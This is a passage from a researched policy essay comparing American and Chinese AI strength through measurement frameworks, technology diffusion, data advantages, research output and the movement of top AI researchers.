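Ding's remedy was to divide the subject in three ways, which CSET lists in its summary of the testimony. The first separates inputs, such as money and researchers, from outputs, such as papers and patents, because a country can spend heavily on inputs without getting much output. Most of Ding's own index had consisted of inputs. In the testimony he paid more attention to quality, and he judged that the United States led in the quality of both inputs and outputs.

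The second method divides the industry into three layers. The foundation layer includes the chips and basic software that the other layers build on. The technology layer consists of general abilities such as recognising speech, and the application layer consists of finished products. Ding thought China was weakest near the bottom. By his figures, the United States accounted for 66 per cent of open-source AI software (programs whose code anyone may use and modify) and China for 13 per cent.

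The wide gap in open-source shares fits what *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (Imbrie, Kania and Laskai, 2020) found, that American companies had created the main software toolkits for AI research. But the gap put China at less of a practical disadvantage than it might appear, because Chinese engineers could use the American tools for free. The shares are better evidence of who was setting the field's direction than of who could use the results. China's weakness in chips, which belong to the same layer, was much more serious.

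A third way to measure AI strength is by subfield. CSET's *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* compares each country's share of the most-cited 1 per cent of research articles. By this measure, China overtook the United States in computer vision, which includes face recognition, in 2017 and in robotics in 2019. It had not overtaken the United States in natural language processing, the field that produced GPT-3. An American official who followed surveillance cameras and one who followed translation software could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about China, both with good evidence.

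Imbrie and colleagues applied this approach fully and gave no overall score. They listed each country's strengths and weaknesses in chips, data, algorithms, talent, funding and several other factors. On data, for instance, they concluded that neither country had a general advantage, and that a comparison made sense only for a particular industry or use. This is more informative than a ranking and avoids false precision, but readers have to weigh the factors themselves. A member of Congress, for example, still had to decide whether an American lead in chips mattered more than a Chinese lead in applications.

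### Does invention matter less than use?

Ding later argued that diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, mattered more for long-run growth than innovation, a country's ability to produce something new to the world. He thought most comparisons, including the more careful ones, measured the wrong thing because they concentrated on innovation.

In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding classes AI with electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, has uses in almost every industry and needs many further inventions before its benefits appear. Electricity did little for productivity until manufacturers reorganised their factories around it. Between 1870 and 1914, the American economy grew faster than the British or the German. Ding attributes this to American firms spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across nearly all of industry, rather than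 to any lead in the new sectors of electricity and chemicals.

Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it was much better at inventing technology than at spreading it. He compared the country with the Soviet Union, whose scientific strength Western analysts had overrated for the same reason. His main evidence was this:

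- American firms had an average cloud adoption rate of more than 85 per cent in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. Cloud computing lets a company rent computing power over the internet, and it is how most businesses would get access to AI.
- Chinese businesses had been slow to take up industrial software, robots and smart sensors. By 2020 fewer than one in ten small and medium-sized firms had started projects that used data to predict and improve their operations.
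- China ranked 83rd in the world on an International Telecommunication Union index of access to digital technology and its use, 67 places behind the United States.
- Only 29 Chinese universities employed anyone who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021, compared with 159 in the United States. Ding took this as a rough sign of how many places could train competent AI engineers.

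He also sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a widely used ranking from the World Intellectual Property Organization, into those for innovation and those for diffusion. China's average rank was 13.8 on innovation, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 on diffusion, compared with America's 26.9.

This last exercise has the same weakness as any other index, since Ding decided which indicators belonged in which group. The other evidence is more concrete but indirect, because it concerns older technologies, and some of it was five years old when he testified. The surveys that Castro and colleagues used provide the one direct comparison of AI adoption from the period, and they put China ahead. Ding's evidence and the surveys can be reconciled if many Chinese managers were keen to say they were adopting AI while their firms lacked the software to do much with it, but that is a guess.

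Ding told the senators that his argument applied to economic competition and had less bearing on military power or control of supply chains, where being first could matter more. He also noted that the gap between having AI and using it seriously was not unique to China. In an April 2024 survey, only 7 per cent of American respondents said they used ChatGPT every day.

The best reply to Ding agrees that diffusion is decisive but disputes that China is bad at it. China's slow adoption of office software in 2018 may be a poor guide to how it will adopt AI, because a country can skip a stage, as China did when its consumers went from cash to mobile payments. China also has an enormous manufacturing sector that could use AI and a government that wants it to. The HBS AI Institute describes a working paper by Meg Rithmire and Hao Chen that makes roughly this case. They argue that China treats AI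 as an input to production in factories, robots and logistics, and that this could let its firms move faster and produce more cheaply than their competitors. They also note that deployment is still concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai, which partly supports Ding's view.

China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026) reports that 602 million Chinese people were using generative AI in December 2025, almost two and a half times as many as a year before. That was 42.8 per cent of the population, compared with 54.6 per cent in the United States. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) gives 89 per cent for China, but it covers only adults who were already online and counts anyone who had used an AI tool in the past year.

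Industry matters more to Ding's argument than chatbots do. China's state planning agency cited figures that put the share of industrial firms using AI at 47.5 per cent, up from 9.6 per cent a year earlier. Factories rarely change that quickly, and the number probably includes many small trials. Chinese officials also had good reason to publish it, since the Communist Party's leadership had called in October 2025 for much wider use of AI in industry.

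The Wire China (2026), however, reported early in the year that AI adoption was still significantly lower in China than in the United States. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* found that surveys of the two countries contradicted each other depending on the criteria, and considered it unclear whether China had any advantage in diffusion. Ding was probably right about China's diffusion deficit from 2018 to 2023, at least outside consumer technology. By 2026 the gap in the number of people and firms using AI had narrowed considerably. It is much harder to tell whether the gap in productivity, the subject of his theory, had also narrowed, because most of these surveys measure whether people use AI and not how much more they produce with it.

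## Did China's data give it an advantage?

Kai-Fu Lee wrote in *AI Superpowers* that data had become the new oil and "China is the new Saudi Arabia", his most famous line, which The Wire China quoted in its profile of him. Gao and Wu reported in *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (2018) that he called data China's most significant advantage at the China Development Forum in September 2018. He said China had dozens of times as much data as the United States from mobile payments, meal deliveries and shared bikes.

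Lending shows how more data is supposed to give a company an advantage. A payments company has records of what millions of people bought and which of them repaid earlier loans. It uses software to find buying patterns that distinguish good borrowers from bad ones. More users provide more examples of each pattern, and more information about each user provides more patterns to look for. Both improve the company's predictions of who will repay, so it can offer cheaper loans. These attract more users, whose records improve the predictions again.

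Each turn of this loop usually brings a smaller improvement than the last. In the simplest statistical case, such as estimating what share of a certain type of borrower will default, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. China has about four times as many people as the United States, but four times as many examples would only halve the error. The error of machine-learning systems falls at different rates, but they too need more and more data for each further improvement.

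Lee's figures also depended on the comparison he chose. He told CBBC Focus, a British business magazine about China, that Tencent and Alibaba had over a hundred times as much payment data as PayPal, and probably ten times as much as either Mastercard or Visa. The card networks are the better comparison, since Americans mostly paid by card. Ten times as much as each network would be five times as much as the two combined, which is still a big lead.

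### Sheehan's five dimensions

Matt Sheehan thought that asking who had more data was too crude. In MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), he compared data to labour, where workers' skills matter as much as their number. He split data into five dimensions and judged which country was ahead on each.

| Dimension | Meaning | Ahead in 2019 | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many users a company has | Neither | Chinese companies had the largest home market, but American ones had users all over the world |
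| Depth | How much a company knows about each user | China | People in Chinese cities did far more of their daily business through smartphones |
| Quality | How accurate and well organised the records are | United States | American records were more reliable, and more of them were already in digital form |
| Diversity | How varied the users are | United States | American platforms served more languages, ethnicities and nationalities |
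| Access | How easily companies and officials can get data from public places | China | Chinese cities had huge camera networks and shared the footage with private firms |

Sheehan pointed out that WeChat had 1.1 billion users and Facebook 2.3 billion. Companies collect data wherever they have customers, including abroad. Lee's comparison of China with Saudi Arabia doesn't account for this, and neither does Jeffrey Ding's index, which counted mobile users by country. Sheehan still called the quantity of data a tie, because a Chinese company could grow very fast within China.

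Lee's case was strongest on the depth of data about each user. MacroPolo's *The Data* lists what users could do inside WeChat's payment service, including borrowing money, paying for electricity, booking trains and hotels, ordering dinner and hiring a bike. Facebook had data on which pages its users liked, but much less on what they did offline.

Deep data is of little use if it is inaccurate. Sheehan imagined the Chinese government training a system to warn of dangerous smog days in advance. If officials had recorded pollution levels inaccurately, the system would learn false correlations and give bad warnings. He thought such errors were common in Chinese public and private records. Hospitals had a related problem, since nobody can train a diagnostic system on thousands of handwritten slips.

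Data diversity favored the United States, though not in every respect. A face-recognition system trained on a billion Chinese faces may work poorly in Norway or Ethiopia. But Chinese companies had detailed records on both the rich of Shanghai and poor farmers in Guizhou, and Sheehan thought this could help them sell to other developing countries.

He called his verdicts a "relatively subjective" snapshot and asked readers for ways to measure the five dimensions properly. The importance of each dimension depends on the product, so two wins each and a tie do not mean the two countries were equal overall. A food-delivery company needs depth, while a company that sells translation software abroad needs diversity.

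Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, said in the South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* that the "myth" of a Chinese advantage was also helping to bolster arguments against privacy regulation in the United States. If data decided the race, any law that limited its collection would appear to help China.

### Can shopping data help an army?

Helen Toner told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2019 that data is much less flexible than oil. Almost any engine can burn oil, but data helps mainly with the task it describes. Jason Matheny, then the director of CSET and a member of the NSCAI, likewise said in CSET's *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China* that data is not "a general-purpose resource". The NSCAI's scorecard nevertheless put China ahead on data as a whole.

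In 2020, Ryseff's *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* described a common worry that data, rather than elite researchers and fast computers, now determined who used AI best. CSET's *Messier than Oil*, published the same year, accepted that the Chinese government had access to vast quantities of commercial data but concluded that this was unlikely to give it an advantage in military operations.

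If a government gave its army a billion mobile payment records, they would not help the army build software that picks out enemy tanks in drone footage. Each record is a short row of entries, such as who paid whom, how much and when. To learn from these records, a lender's software also needs an outcome for each customer, such as whether they repaid a loan. The tank-spotting software needs pictures on which somebody has marked each tank and its type, and these should show the right vehicles from above, in snow, in smoke and under camouflage.

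Even photographs of city traffic would help only a little, because they show the wrong vehicles from the wrong angle. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the CSET paper by the online-teaching company DeepLearning.AI, similarly says that civilian driving data would not help a self-driving tank cross ground full of shell holes.

The CSET researchers proposed a different test of who was ahead. For each application, they asked which country had first stored, cleaned and labelled enough suitable data to start training a system. By that test, an army with a modest set of well-labelled drone pictures would be ahead of one with a large store of unsorted video. Goldman and Grossman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, similarly advise American officers that armed forces should compete on how well they collect data, build models from it and get those models into use.

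The CSET finding was about weapons and operations in the field. Payment records are still valuable to a spy agency or a police force, because they can show where a person goes and whether that person is in debt.

### Face recognition

China's data gave it an advantage in face recognition, because Chinese police had the video that commercial developers needed. Face recognition systems learn from video of many people at many angles, which street cameras record all day.

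In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested whether the footage made a difference. They identified nearly all of China's face-recognition companies and matched them to government contracts and to an official register of new software. They compared police contracts with one another, rather than companies that had police contracts with companies that had none, because the police might choose better firms and a contract also brings money and connections. They classed a contract as rich in data if the local authorities had already bought more high-resolution cameras than those in the median area.

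Companies with data-rich contracts later released about two more commercial products over three years than companies with data-poor contracts. They also produced more software for the government, so the police work had not simply taken engineers away from other projects. The two groups had shown no such difference before the contracts. The economists also ruled out extra capital, reputation and ties to local officials as explanations for the result.

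This is the best evidence that Chinese data helped Chinese AI companies, but Beraja and colleagues counted products without assessing their quality. They also compared Chinese companies only with each other, so they could not measure how much of China's lead over foreign rivals came from police footage. They wrote that government data "may have contributed" to that lead. SCCEI's *Has Access to Government Data Given China's AI Firms an Innovation Edge?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, stated without qualification that it had helped.

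The cameras were also less capable than their number suggested. Sheehan wrote in 2019 that many had no AI software, and that the authorities often could not store the footage from the others or combine it with other records. But police and companies did not need a perfect national network to train good face-recognition systems, and some used such systems to track the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China.

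### Did Beijing win by hoarding data?

Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and David Feith, a former State Department official, made a different argument for a Chinese advantage in a November 2021 *New York Times* article, an extract of which appeared as CNAS's *The Most Powerful Data Broker in the World Is Winning the War* (2021). They were concerned more with who controlled data than with how much of it Chinese people produced. They argued that Beijing was keeping Chinese data away from foreigners while gathering other countries' data by legal and illegal means. They concluded that China was winning "so far" and that the West was "barely even engaged."

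They were largely right about China's data gathering. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told the Commission that China buys data from brokers, takes it from traffic that crosses its telecoms equipment and uses its position in the drone and self-driving car markets to extend its sensor coverage. He also cited earlier thefts of US government personnel records and of Equifax's credit data on about half of all Americans. These losses are serious mainly because of what a foreign intelligence service can do with the data, since stolen credit files do little to improve a translation program or a chatbot.

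Pottinger and Feith's argument about hoarding was weaker. Keeping data at home helps a country's AI industry only if its own companies can use it, and in 2021 Beijing was making that harder. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a large payments and lending company, in 2020 and pressured Chinese technology firms for the next three years, partly to curb their use of data without state oversight. Lee's picture of companies freely using customer records to improve their products was already out of date when Pottinger and Feith wrote.

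### Language models needed different data

Sheehan ended his 2019 article by warning that new methods might make user data less important and chips and talent more important. He was thinking of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Language models soon had a similar effect because Chinese and American developers could download the same pages from the open web. By 2026, the Commission's staff thought public text gave nobody much of an advantage.

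China had little of this text for its size. The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) puts Chinese at 1.3 per cent of web content and English at nearly half. That figure comes from the internet tracker W3Techs and may overstate the shortage. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a training set in over 1,000 languages, classes Chinese with English among the "high-resource" languages that are most common on the internet.

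Much of the Chinese text is also of very poor quality. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined the character strings that recurred most often in a sample of the Chinese part of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers start from. In 2026, 79.5 per cent of these strings were linked to pornography, gambling and other junk, up from 38 per cent in 2025. These percentages are shares of strings, not of web pages, and they leave out strings of fewer than three characters, which include most ordinary Chinese words. The paper also found that developers can remove most of the junk, since it made up less than 1 per cent of five carefully cleaned Chinese collections.

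Propaganda is harder to filter out because it is well written. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* puts its share at 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in one open collection, about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. The figure reaches 24 per cent for documents about Communist Party plenums.

Much of the better Chinese writing is inside apps. The Next Web reports that WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, do not share their data with outside developers. Most of the Chinese companies that built language models therefore could not use data from the platforms that Lee and others saw as China's great source of data.

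Developers found several ways around the shortage:

- They used English. The English web text in *CCI4.0* (2025), a bilingual training set, comes mainly from Nemotron-CC, a cleaned version of Common Crawl made by the American chip company Nvidia.
- They had models write new text. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company OpenCSG added synthetic, textbook-style Chinese to the *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (2025). Small models trained on the corpus did significantly better on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, although that does not prove that the largest models would gain as much.
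- They may have copied American models. Lohn notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet have all accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

These methods made a shortage of Chinese text less of a handicap but gave China no special advantage, because anyone can generate synthetic text, and whoever has the best model and the most computing power can generate the best text.

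### Data from factories and robots

The claim that China has a data advantage returned in 2026 in a new form. Chen (2026), in *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race*, described building a national supply of Chinese-language data as a "more winnable" contest than the one over technology that the United States restricts. Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) reported that these datasets held over 1,565 petabytes. A year earlier, the official count given in TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025) was about 35,000 datasets and 400 petabytes.

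Citing such totals repeats the old mistake of measuring data by volume. The new figure is nearly three million times the amount of text OpenAI used for GPT-3, so most of it must be non-text data such as images, video and sensor readings. "High-quality" is also the government's own description. The Commission's staff found that 85 per cent of the data on China's open government platforms was incomplete as of 2023, and that the datasets for sale on local exchanges were often duplicates.

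Industrial data are a more plausible source of advantage. Nobody can download a record of how a robot arm moves or when a machine starts to fail, and China has a vast number of factories and robots. *Two Loops* (2026), by the staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, suggests that cheap Chinese models could spread through these factories and produce specialised data that American developers cannot easily match. Staheli (2026) made a similar case to the Commission in *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This is the loop Lee described, but with data from machines instead of shoppers. China has also opened state-funded centres where people train robots, including in Beijing and Shanghai.

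This version fits Toner's argument better than Lee's version did, because the data come from the job the robots will do, but it is still a forecast. Chinese companies regard their internal records as a competitive advantage and are reluctant to share them, so China's large stock of factory data may remain split into thousands of small sets.

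## Was China ahead in AI research and researchers?

China began publishing more AI papers than the United States in 2006, eleven years before its government's 2017 plan to lead in AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019). Between 2011 and 2015, researchers in China published just over 41,000 AI papers and those in the United States published almost 25,500, according to Times Higher Education's *Which countries and universities are leading on AI research?* The debate was mostly about the quality of the papers and where the best researchers, many of them Chinese, chose to work.

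### Papers and patents

Counting papers gives a small variation on a known technique the same weight as the paper that introduced the transformer. Analysts usually correct for this by looking at how often later papers cite each one. They divide a country's average number of citations per paper by the world average for the same field. A score of 1 is average, and 0.85 means 15 per cent fewer citations than average. In the Times Higher Education data, China ranked first for number of papers and 34th for citation impact.

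*The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) attributed 28 per cent of the AI papers published in 2017 to Europe, 25 per cent to China and 17 per cent to the United States. American papers received 83 per cent more citations than the world average. Jeffrey Ding told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2019 that Chinese papers from 2016 received 15 per cent fewer than the world average. Multiplying each country's share of papers by its relative citation rate gives a rough estimate of its share of the world's AI citations, about 21 per cent for China and 31 per cent for the United States.

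The gap was closing fast. Caixin Global's *China is Top Producer of AI Papers, But Researchers Are ‘Isolated’* (2019) reports that China's score rose from 0.72 in 2013 to 0.96 in 2017, while the American score fell from a peak of 1.96 in 2014 to 1.49. If these figures are comparable with the AI Index, the same multiplication for 2017 gives about 24 and 25 per cent for the two countries. Part of the American fall came from better Chinese papers, which raised the world average against which each score is measured.

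The paper totals are also uncertain, since there was no agreed definition of an AI paper. Shoham and colleagues counted about twice as many AI papers as the previous edition of the AI Index had, and about half as many as a Chinese report that used a different database.

Chinese patents raised the same doubts about quality. WIPO (2019), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, found that 17 of the 20 universities and public research bodies with the most AI patent applications were Chinese. But a patent protects an invention only in countries where its owner has filed for it, and filing in each additional country adds fees, translation and legal work. Owners therefore tend to file abroad only for inventions they expect to be valuable. They later filed elsewhere for just 4 per cent of AI applications first filed in China, compared with 32 per cent of those first filed in the United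 States and 40 per cent of those first filed in Japan.

This probably exaggerates the difference in quality, since a Chinese company that sells nothing in Germany has little reason to patent anything there. But China's strength was in universities, which rarely make products. Of the 20 companies with the most AI patent applications, 12 were Japanese, three were American and two were Chinese. Hardly anyone concluded that Japan was about to lead the world in AI, which is a good reason to be cautious about judging China by patent counts too.

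### The Allen Institute's forecast

An average can hide a few outstanding papers among thousands of weak ones, so Cady and Etzioni, of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, concentrated on the most-cited papers. Their study, *China May Overtake US in AI Research* (March 2019), covered more than two million AI papers published up to the end of 2018. They ranked each year's papers by citations and calculated each country's share of the top 10 per cent and the top 1 per cent.

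They used simple rules to assign so many papers to countries. They classed an institution as American if its website ended in .com or .edu, and as Chinese if its website ended in .cn or .hk or its name contained "China", "Chinese" or one of eleven other words, such as "Beijing" or "Tsinghua". A paper counted for a country if at least one author worked there, and any paper in simplified Chinese counted as Chinese.

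Under these rules, the Chinese company Alibaba counted as American, and the Allen Institute itself, whose web address ends in .org, counted as neither Chinese nor American. Cady and Etzioni acknowledged the problem with Alibaba but found .com addresses on less than 2 per cent of Chinese papers and about 5 per cent of American ones, so these errors probably made little difference. They were more puzzled that Microsoft's large Beijing laboratory did not appear among the leading Chinese institutions, and suspected a fault in the data.

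The American share of the most-cited 10 per cent of AI papers had fallen from 47 per cent in 1982 to 29 per cent in 2018, when China's share was 26.5 per cent. Cady and Etzioni drew a straight line through the last five years of each country's figures and extended it. On this projection, China would overtake the United States in the top 10 per cent in early 2020 and in the top 1 per cent in 2025.

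Five years of data is a short basis for forecasting another six or seven, and the figures for 2018 were the least reliable because the data dated from February 2019, when that year's papers had been collecting citations for at most 14 months. Cady and Etzioni thought this delay was more likely to hide China's progress than to exaggerate it, since a country's better work takes time to be recognized.

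### Did China overtake?

China did overtake the United States in the top 10 per cent, and it may have done so before Cady and Etzioni made their forecast. CSET later put the change in 2016, using software trained to recognise AI papers and a larger database, to which it had added CNKI, a major catalogue of Chinese-language research. Etzioni seems to have put it later, since he and a colleague titled their May 2021 follow-up *China is closing in on the US in AI research*. The writer Dror Poleg, using the open research catalogue OpenAlex, also found China ahead by 2022.

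In 2021 China had about 1.65 times as many papers in the top 10 per cent as the United States, calculated from CSET's figures for joint papers, those with authors in both countries. Joint papers made up 28 per cent of the American total and about 17 per cent of the Chinese one. Since these are the same papers, the ratio of the Chinese total to the American one is 28 ÷ 17. Without the joint papers, China had nearly twice as many as the United States.

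The forecast for the top 1 per cent is harder to judge. Gordon (2022) reported in *Fortune* on a Japanese government institute's finding that, across all fields of science, Chinese institutions produced 27.2 per cent of the top 1 per cent of papers from 2019, more than American institutions did. Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) found that in 2024 China published as many AI papers as the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined, and received more than 40 per cent of the world's citation attention. Given those shares, China had probably overtaken the United States in the top 1 per cent of AI papers by 2025 or was close to doing so.

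The American lead lasted longer on more selective measures. China passed the United States in total AI papers in 2006 and in the top 10 per cent about a decade later. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI, notes that American institutions still dominated the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022.

### Citations or conferences?

CSET had made a fuller comparison in *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, and the result depended on how its analysts chose the best papers. When they ranked papers by citations, China had half as many as the United States in the top 5 per cent in 2010 and the same number in 2019. When they used papers from 13 leading AI conferences, China's share rose from 13 to 31 per cent over those years while the American share fell from 55 to 51 per cent, which left China at about three-fifths of the American figure.

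Both measures have biases, which do not all favour the same country. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* lists several problems with citations. Authors often cite survey papers, which summarise a field without adding to it. A paper on a very narrow topic may collect citations because there is nothing else to cite. Some groups of researchers agree to cite one another. MacroPolo found that studies using citations tended to give China a much larger share of AI research, especially when they covered more than 100,000 papers and set a low bar for counting a paper as highly cited.

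Citation counts also depend on the size of the home audience. CSET found that highly cited Chinese papers got 65 per cent of their citations from within China. As the number of Chinese AI researchers grows, more people are likely to know and cite a Chinese paper, even if the paper is no better. But citations can also understate Chinese work. Foreigners may overlook good papers from universities they have never heard of, and recent papers have had less time to gather citations, which puts the country that is improving faster at a disadvantage.

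Expert reviewers judge conference papers before anyone can cite them. This avoids the delay of waiting for citations and makes it harder for authors to inflate their results by citing friends. But reviewers have their own prejudices, which hiding authors' names only partly removes. The choice of conference also matters. At the February 2018 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which covers the whole field, Shoham and colleagues counted 268 accepted papers from the United States and 265 from China. The acceptance rates were 29 per cent for American papers and 21 per cent for Chinese papers, so Chinese researchers must have submitted about 1,260 papers and Americans about 920.

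Joint papers complicate either comparison, because CSET gives each country full credit for them. In 2019, 24 per cent of each country's highly cited AI papers were written with researchers in the other. Cady and Etzioni had found that only about 5.5 per cent of AI papers of all kinds were joint. Removing the joint papers from the highly cited group would take the same number from each country, so they cannot explain why the two were level.

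Across all fields between 2010 and 2022, 33 per cent of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors reached the top 10 per cent for citations, compared with 10 per cent of China's other papers, which matches the world average. This does not prove that foreign co-authors made the papers better, since good researchers find partners abroad more easily and a joint paper has a home audience in both countries. In AI specifically, CSET found that much of China's gain on the United States came from papers without foreign co-authors.

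### Was the research foundational?

Many sceptics accepted that Chinese researchers published a great deal and that others cited their work, but thought they mostly refined and applied other people's ideas. McKinsey consultants wrote in 2017 that China lagged behind the United States and the United Kingdom in fundamental research. Several Chinese researchers agreed, writing in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2021 that "truly original ideas and breakthrough technologies are lacking" in China.

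CSET's work gives this view some support. Its analysts grouped papers into clusters by citation links, each roughly corresponding to a research topic, and looked for clusters with an unusually large share of either country's best papers. China's were in general computer vision and in applications of AI to surveillance and industry. The American ones were in new deep learning methods, such as transformers and deep reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error, as AlphaGo did), and in AI ethics and safety.

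Work on vision can be foundational too. In 2015, four researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory invented the residual network, which lets information skip layers so that engineers can train much deeper networks. They built it to recognise images, but the Google researchers who designed the transformer used the same technique. The example also shows how hard it is to credit an idea to one country, since the four did the work in China for an American company.

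The judgement also relies partly on hindsight. In 2019 it was reasonable to think that computer vision, with its uses in cars, factories and hospitals, would matter more than software that predicts the next word. The success of models such as GPT-3 then made the Americans' strongest topics the most important.

A country strong in computer vision could also lead the overall count of AI papers without leading in natural language processing, because vision is such a popular topic. About 32 per cent of AI papers between 2017 and 2022 concerned vision and only 11 per cent natural language processing, according to CSET figures reported by OODA Loop, a technology news site. Chinese researchers had concentrated on vision early. TechNode (2019) reported that they were writing about 6,500 vision papers a year, more than double the number on their next most popular topic.

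CSET found that from 2018 to 2022 Chinese researchers published more highly cited AI papers than Americans overall, but fewer in machine learning and in natural language processing. For the same years, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, found China ahead in machine learning and about level in natural language processing. It used a different database, searched for papers by keyword and divided the credit for joint papers among their authors. The American lead in these two fields was therefore small enough to depend on the method. For papers from 2021 to 2025, Poleg's *U.S. vs. China AI Research by Topic* still found China ahead on most of the large applied topics and the United States stronger in some frontier areas, although it counted papers without judging their quality.

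Awards are somewhat better evidence for the sceptics. Cady and Etzioni found the United States "firmly ahead" in best-paper awards at AI conferences, despite several Chinese winners since 2012. They also warned that award committees' choices could be idiosyncratic.

The two countries also differed in who did the research. Shoham and colleagues found that universities accounted for about 92 per cent of China's AI papers in 2017 and 81 per cent of America's, and that companies' share of papers was 6.6 times as large in the United States. The transformer, AlphaGo and GPT-3 all came from laboratories outside universities. Companies could pay for larger experiments than most professors could.

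Chinese companies might have been doing good work without publishing it. Plaintext Group, which examined their thin record at top conferences, thought secret research was possible and suggested that two military AI centres were the most likely places for it. It doubted that China did not care about publishing at such conferences. Secrecy also hides American work. CSET warns that papers are a poor guide to any field that companies or armed forces dominate.

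The claim that China was weak in foundational research was therefore right about the most important new methods, at least until the early 2020s. But it was wrong to say that Chinese researchers could only copy by 2019, when they were publishing nearly a third of the papers at the leading conferences.

### How many researchers, and how good?

China's position in AI talent depends on who is counted. The broadest figures, such as Allison and Schmidt's count of computer science graduates, favoured China. Most of those graduates would not work in AI, and few would invent anything new. Ding's index, which counted AI experts, gave China half the American share.

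China did worse still in counts of the people doing the most advanced work. The best-known counts use the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which many researchers consider the leading AI conference. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) examined the 113 authors whose papers the organisers of NeurIPS 2018 had chosen for talks, roughly the top 1 per cent. Ten were born in China, and all ten worked at or were about to join American institutions. Among all 3,824 authors with accepted papers, about a quarter were Chinese-born. About 59 per cent of these were at American institutions and 33 per cent at Chinese ones.

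Kai-Fu Lee thought competent engineers would be enough, so he had reason to prefer the graduate figures. The NSCAI's commissioners had reason to prefer the NeurIPS figures because they put more weight on exceptional talent.

### Where did the best researchers go?

MacroPolo expanded its work into the Global AI Talent Tracker, which covered 675 authors from a random sample of 175 papers at NeurIPS 2019. Its researchers searched personal websites and LinkedIn to find where each author had studied and worked. They used the country of an author's first degree as a proxy for country of origin. This misclassifies people who left China to attend college in the United States, but it is right for most people.

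According to MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), China was the largest source of these researchers and the United States by far the largest employer. About 29 per cent had taken their first degrees in China. Of those, 56 per cent were now in the United States and 34 per cent in China. Of the Chinese researchers who had done graduate work in the United States, 88 per cent had stayed. (The figure in the 2018 study was 78 per cent, but the sample was only 14 people.) At American institutions, 27 per cent of the researchers had Chinese first degrees, nearly as many as the 31 per cent with American ones.

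The American lead in research talent was large, but it depended heavily on researchers from China. MacroPolo calculated that if all of them went home, the United States would lose 29 per cent of its top researchers, China would more than double its number, and the gap between the two countries would shrink by two-thirds.

Relations between the American and Chinese governments worsened over the next few years, and many people expected Chinese researchers to leave the United States. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had come from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The share who stayed was close to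 the historical rate of around 90 per cent for Chinese students who take doctorates in the United States, so there was no exodus from this group.

The ten who moved to Chinese institutions were unusually accomplished, which a count of departures does not capture. Five became professors at leading universities, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and two founded companies. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi language models.

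Sheehan and Zhuang's method also cannot detect people who never came. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which covers 867 authors from NeurIPS 2022, is better evidence on them. The table compares the two conferences, mostly using figures that Sheehan and Zhuang give. The 2022 figure for American first degrees comes from a press report quoted by OODA Loop.

| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
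|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | about 18% |
| Working at a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% |
| Working at an American institution | 59% | 42% |

The margin of error is about 7 percentage points in each year, so China's gains are too large to be an accident of sampling. MacroPolo did not publish the share of researchers from China who were working there in 2022, but one can estimate it. If nearly everyone at Chinese institutions had taken a first degree in China, then the 28 per cent of researchers at those institutions made up about 60 per cent of the 47 per cent who came from China. The same calculation for 2019 gives 38 per cent, close to the 37 per cent that Sheehan and Zhuang report. By this estimate, most researchers from China worked at Chinese institutions in 2022, up from a minority three years earlier.

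The new shares of 42 and 28 per cent are also almost exactly what MacroPolo's imaginary mass departure would have produced. Nearly all the researchers already in the United States had stayed, but China had trained many more researchers and kept a larger proportion of them. Sheehan and Zhuang think this is partly because researchers no longer had to move to the United States to work on the most advanced systems.

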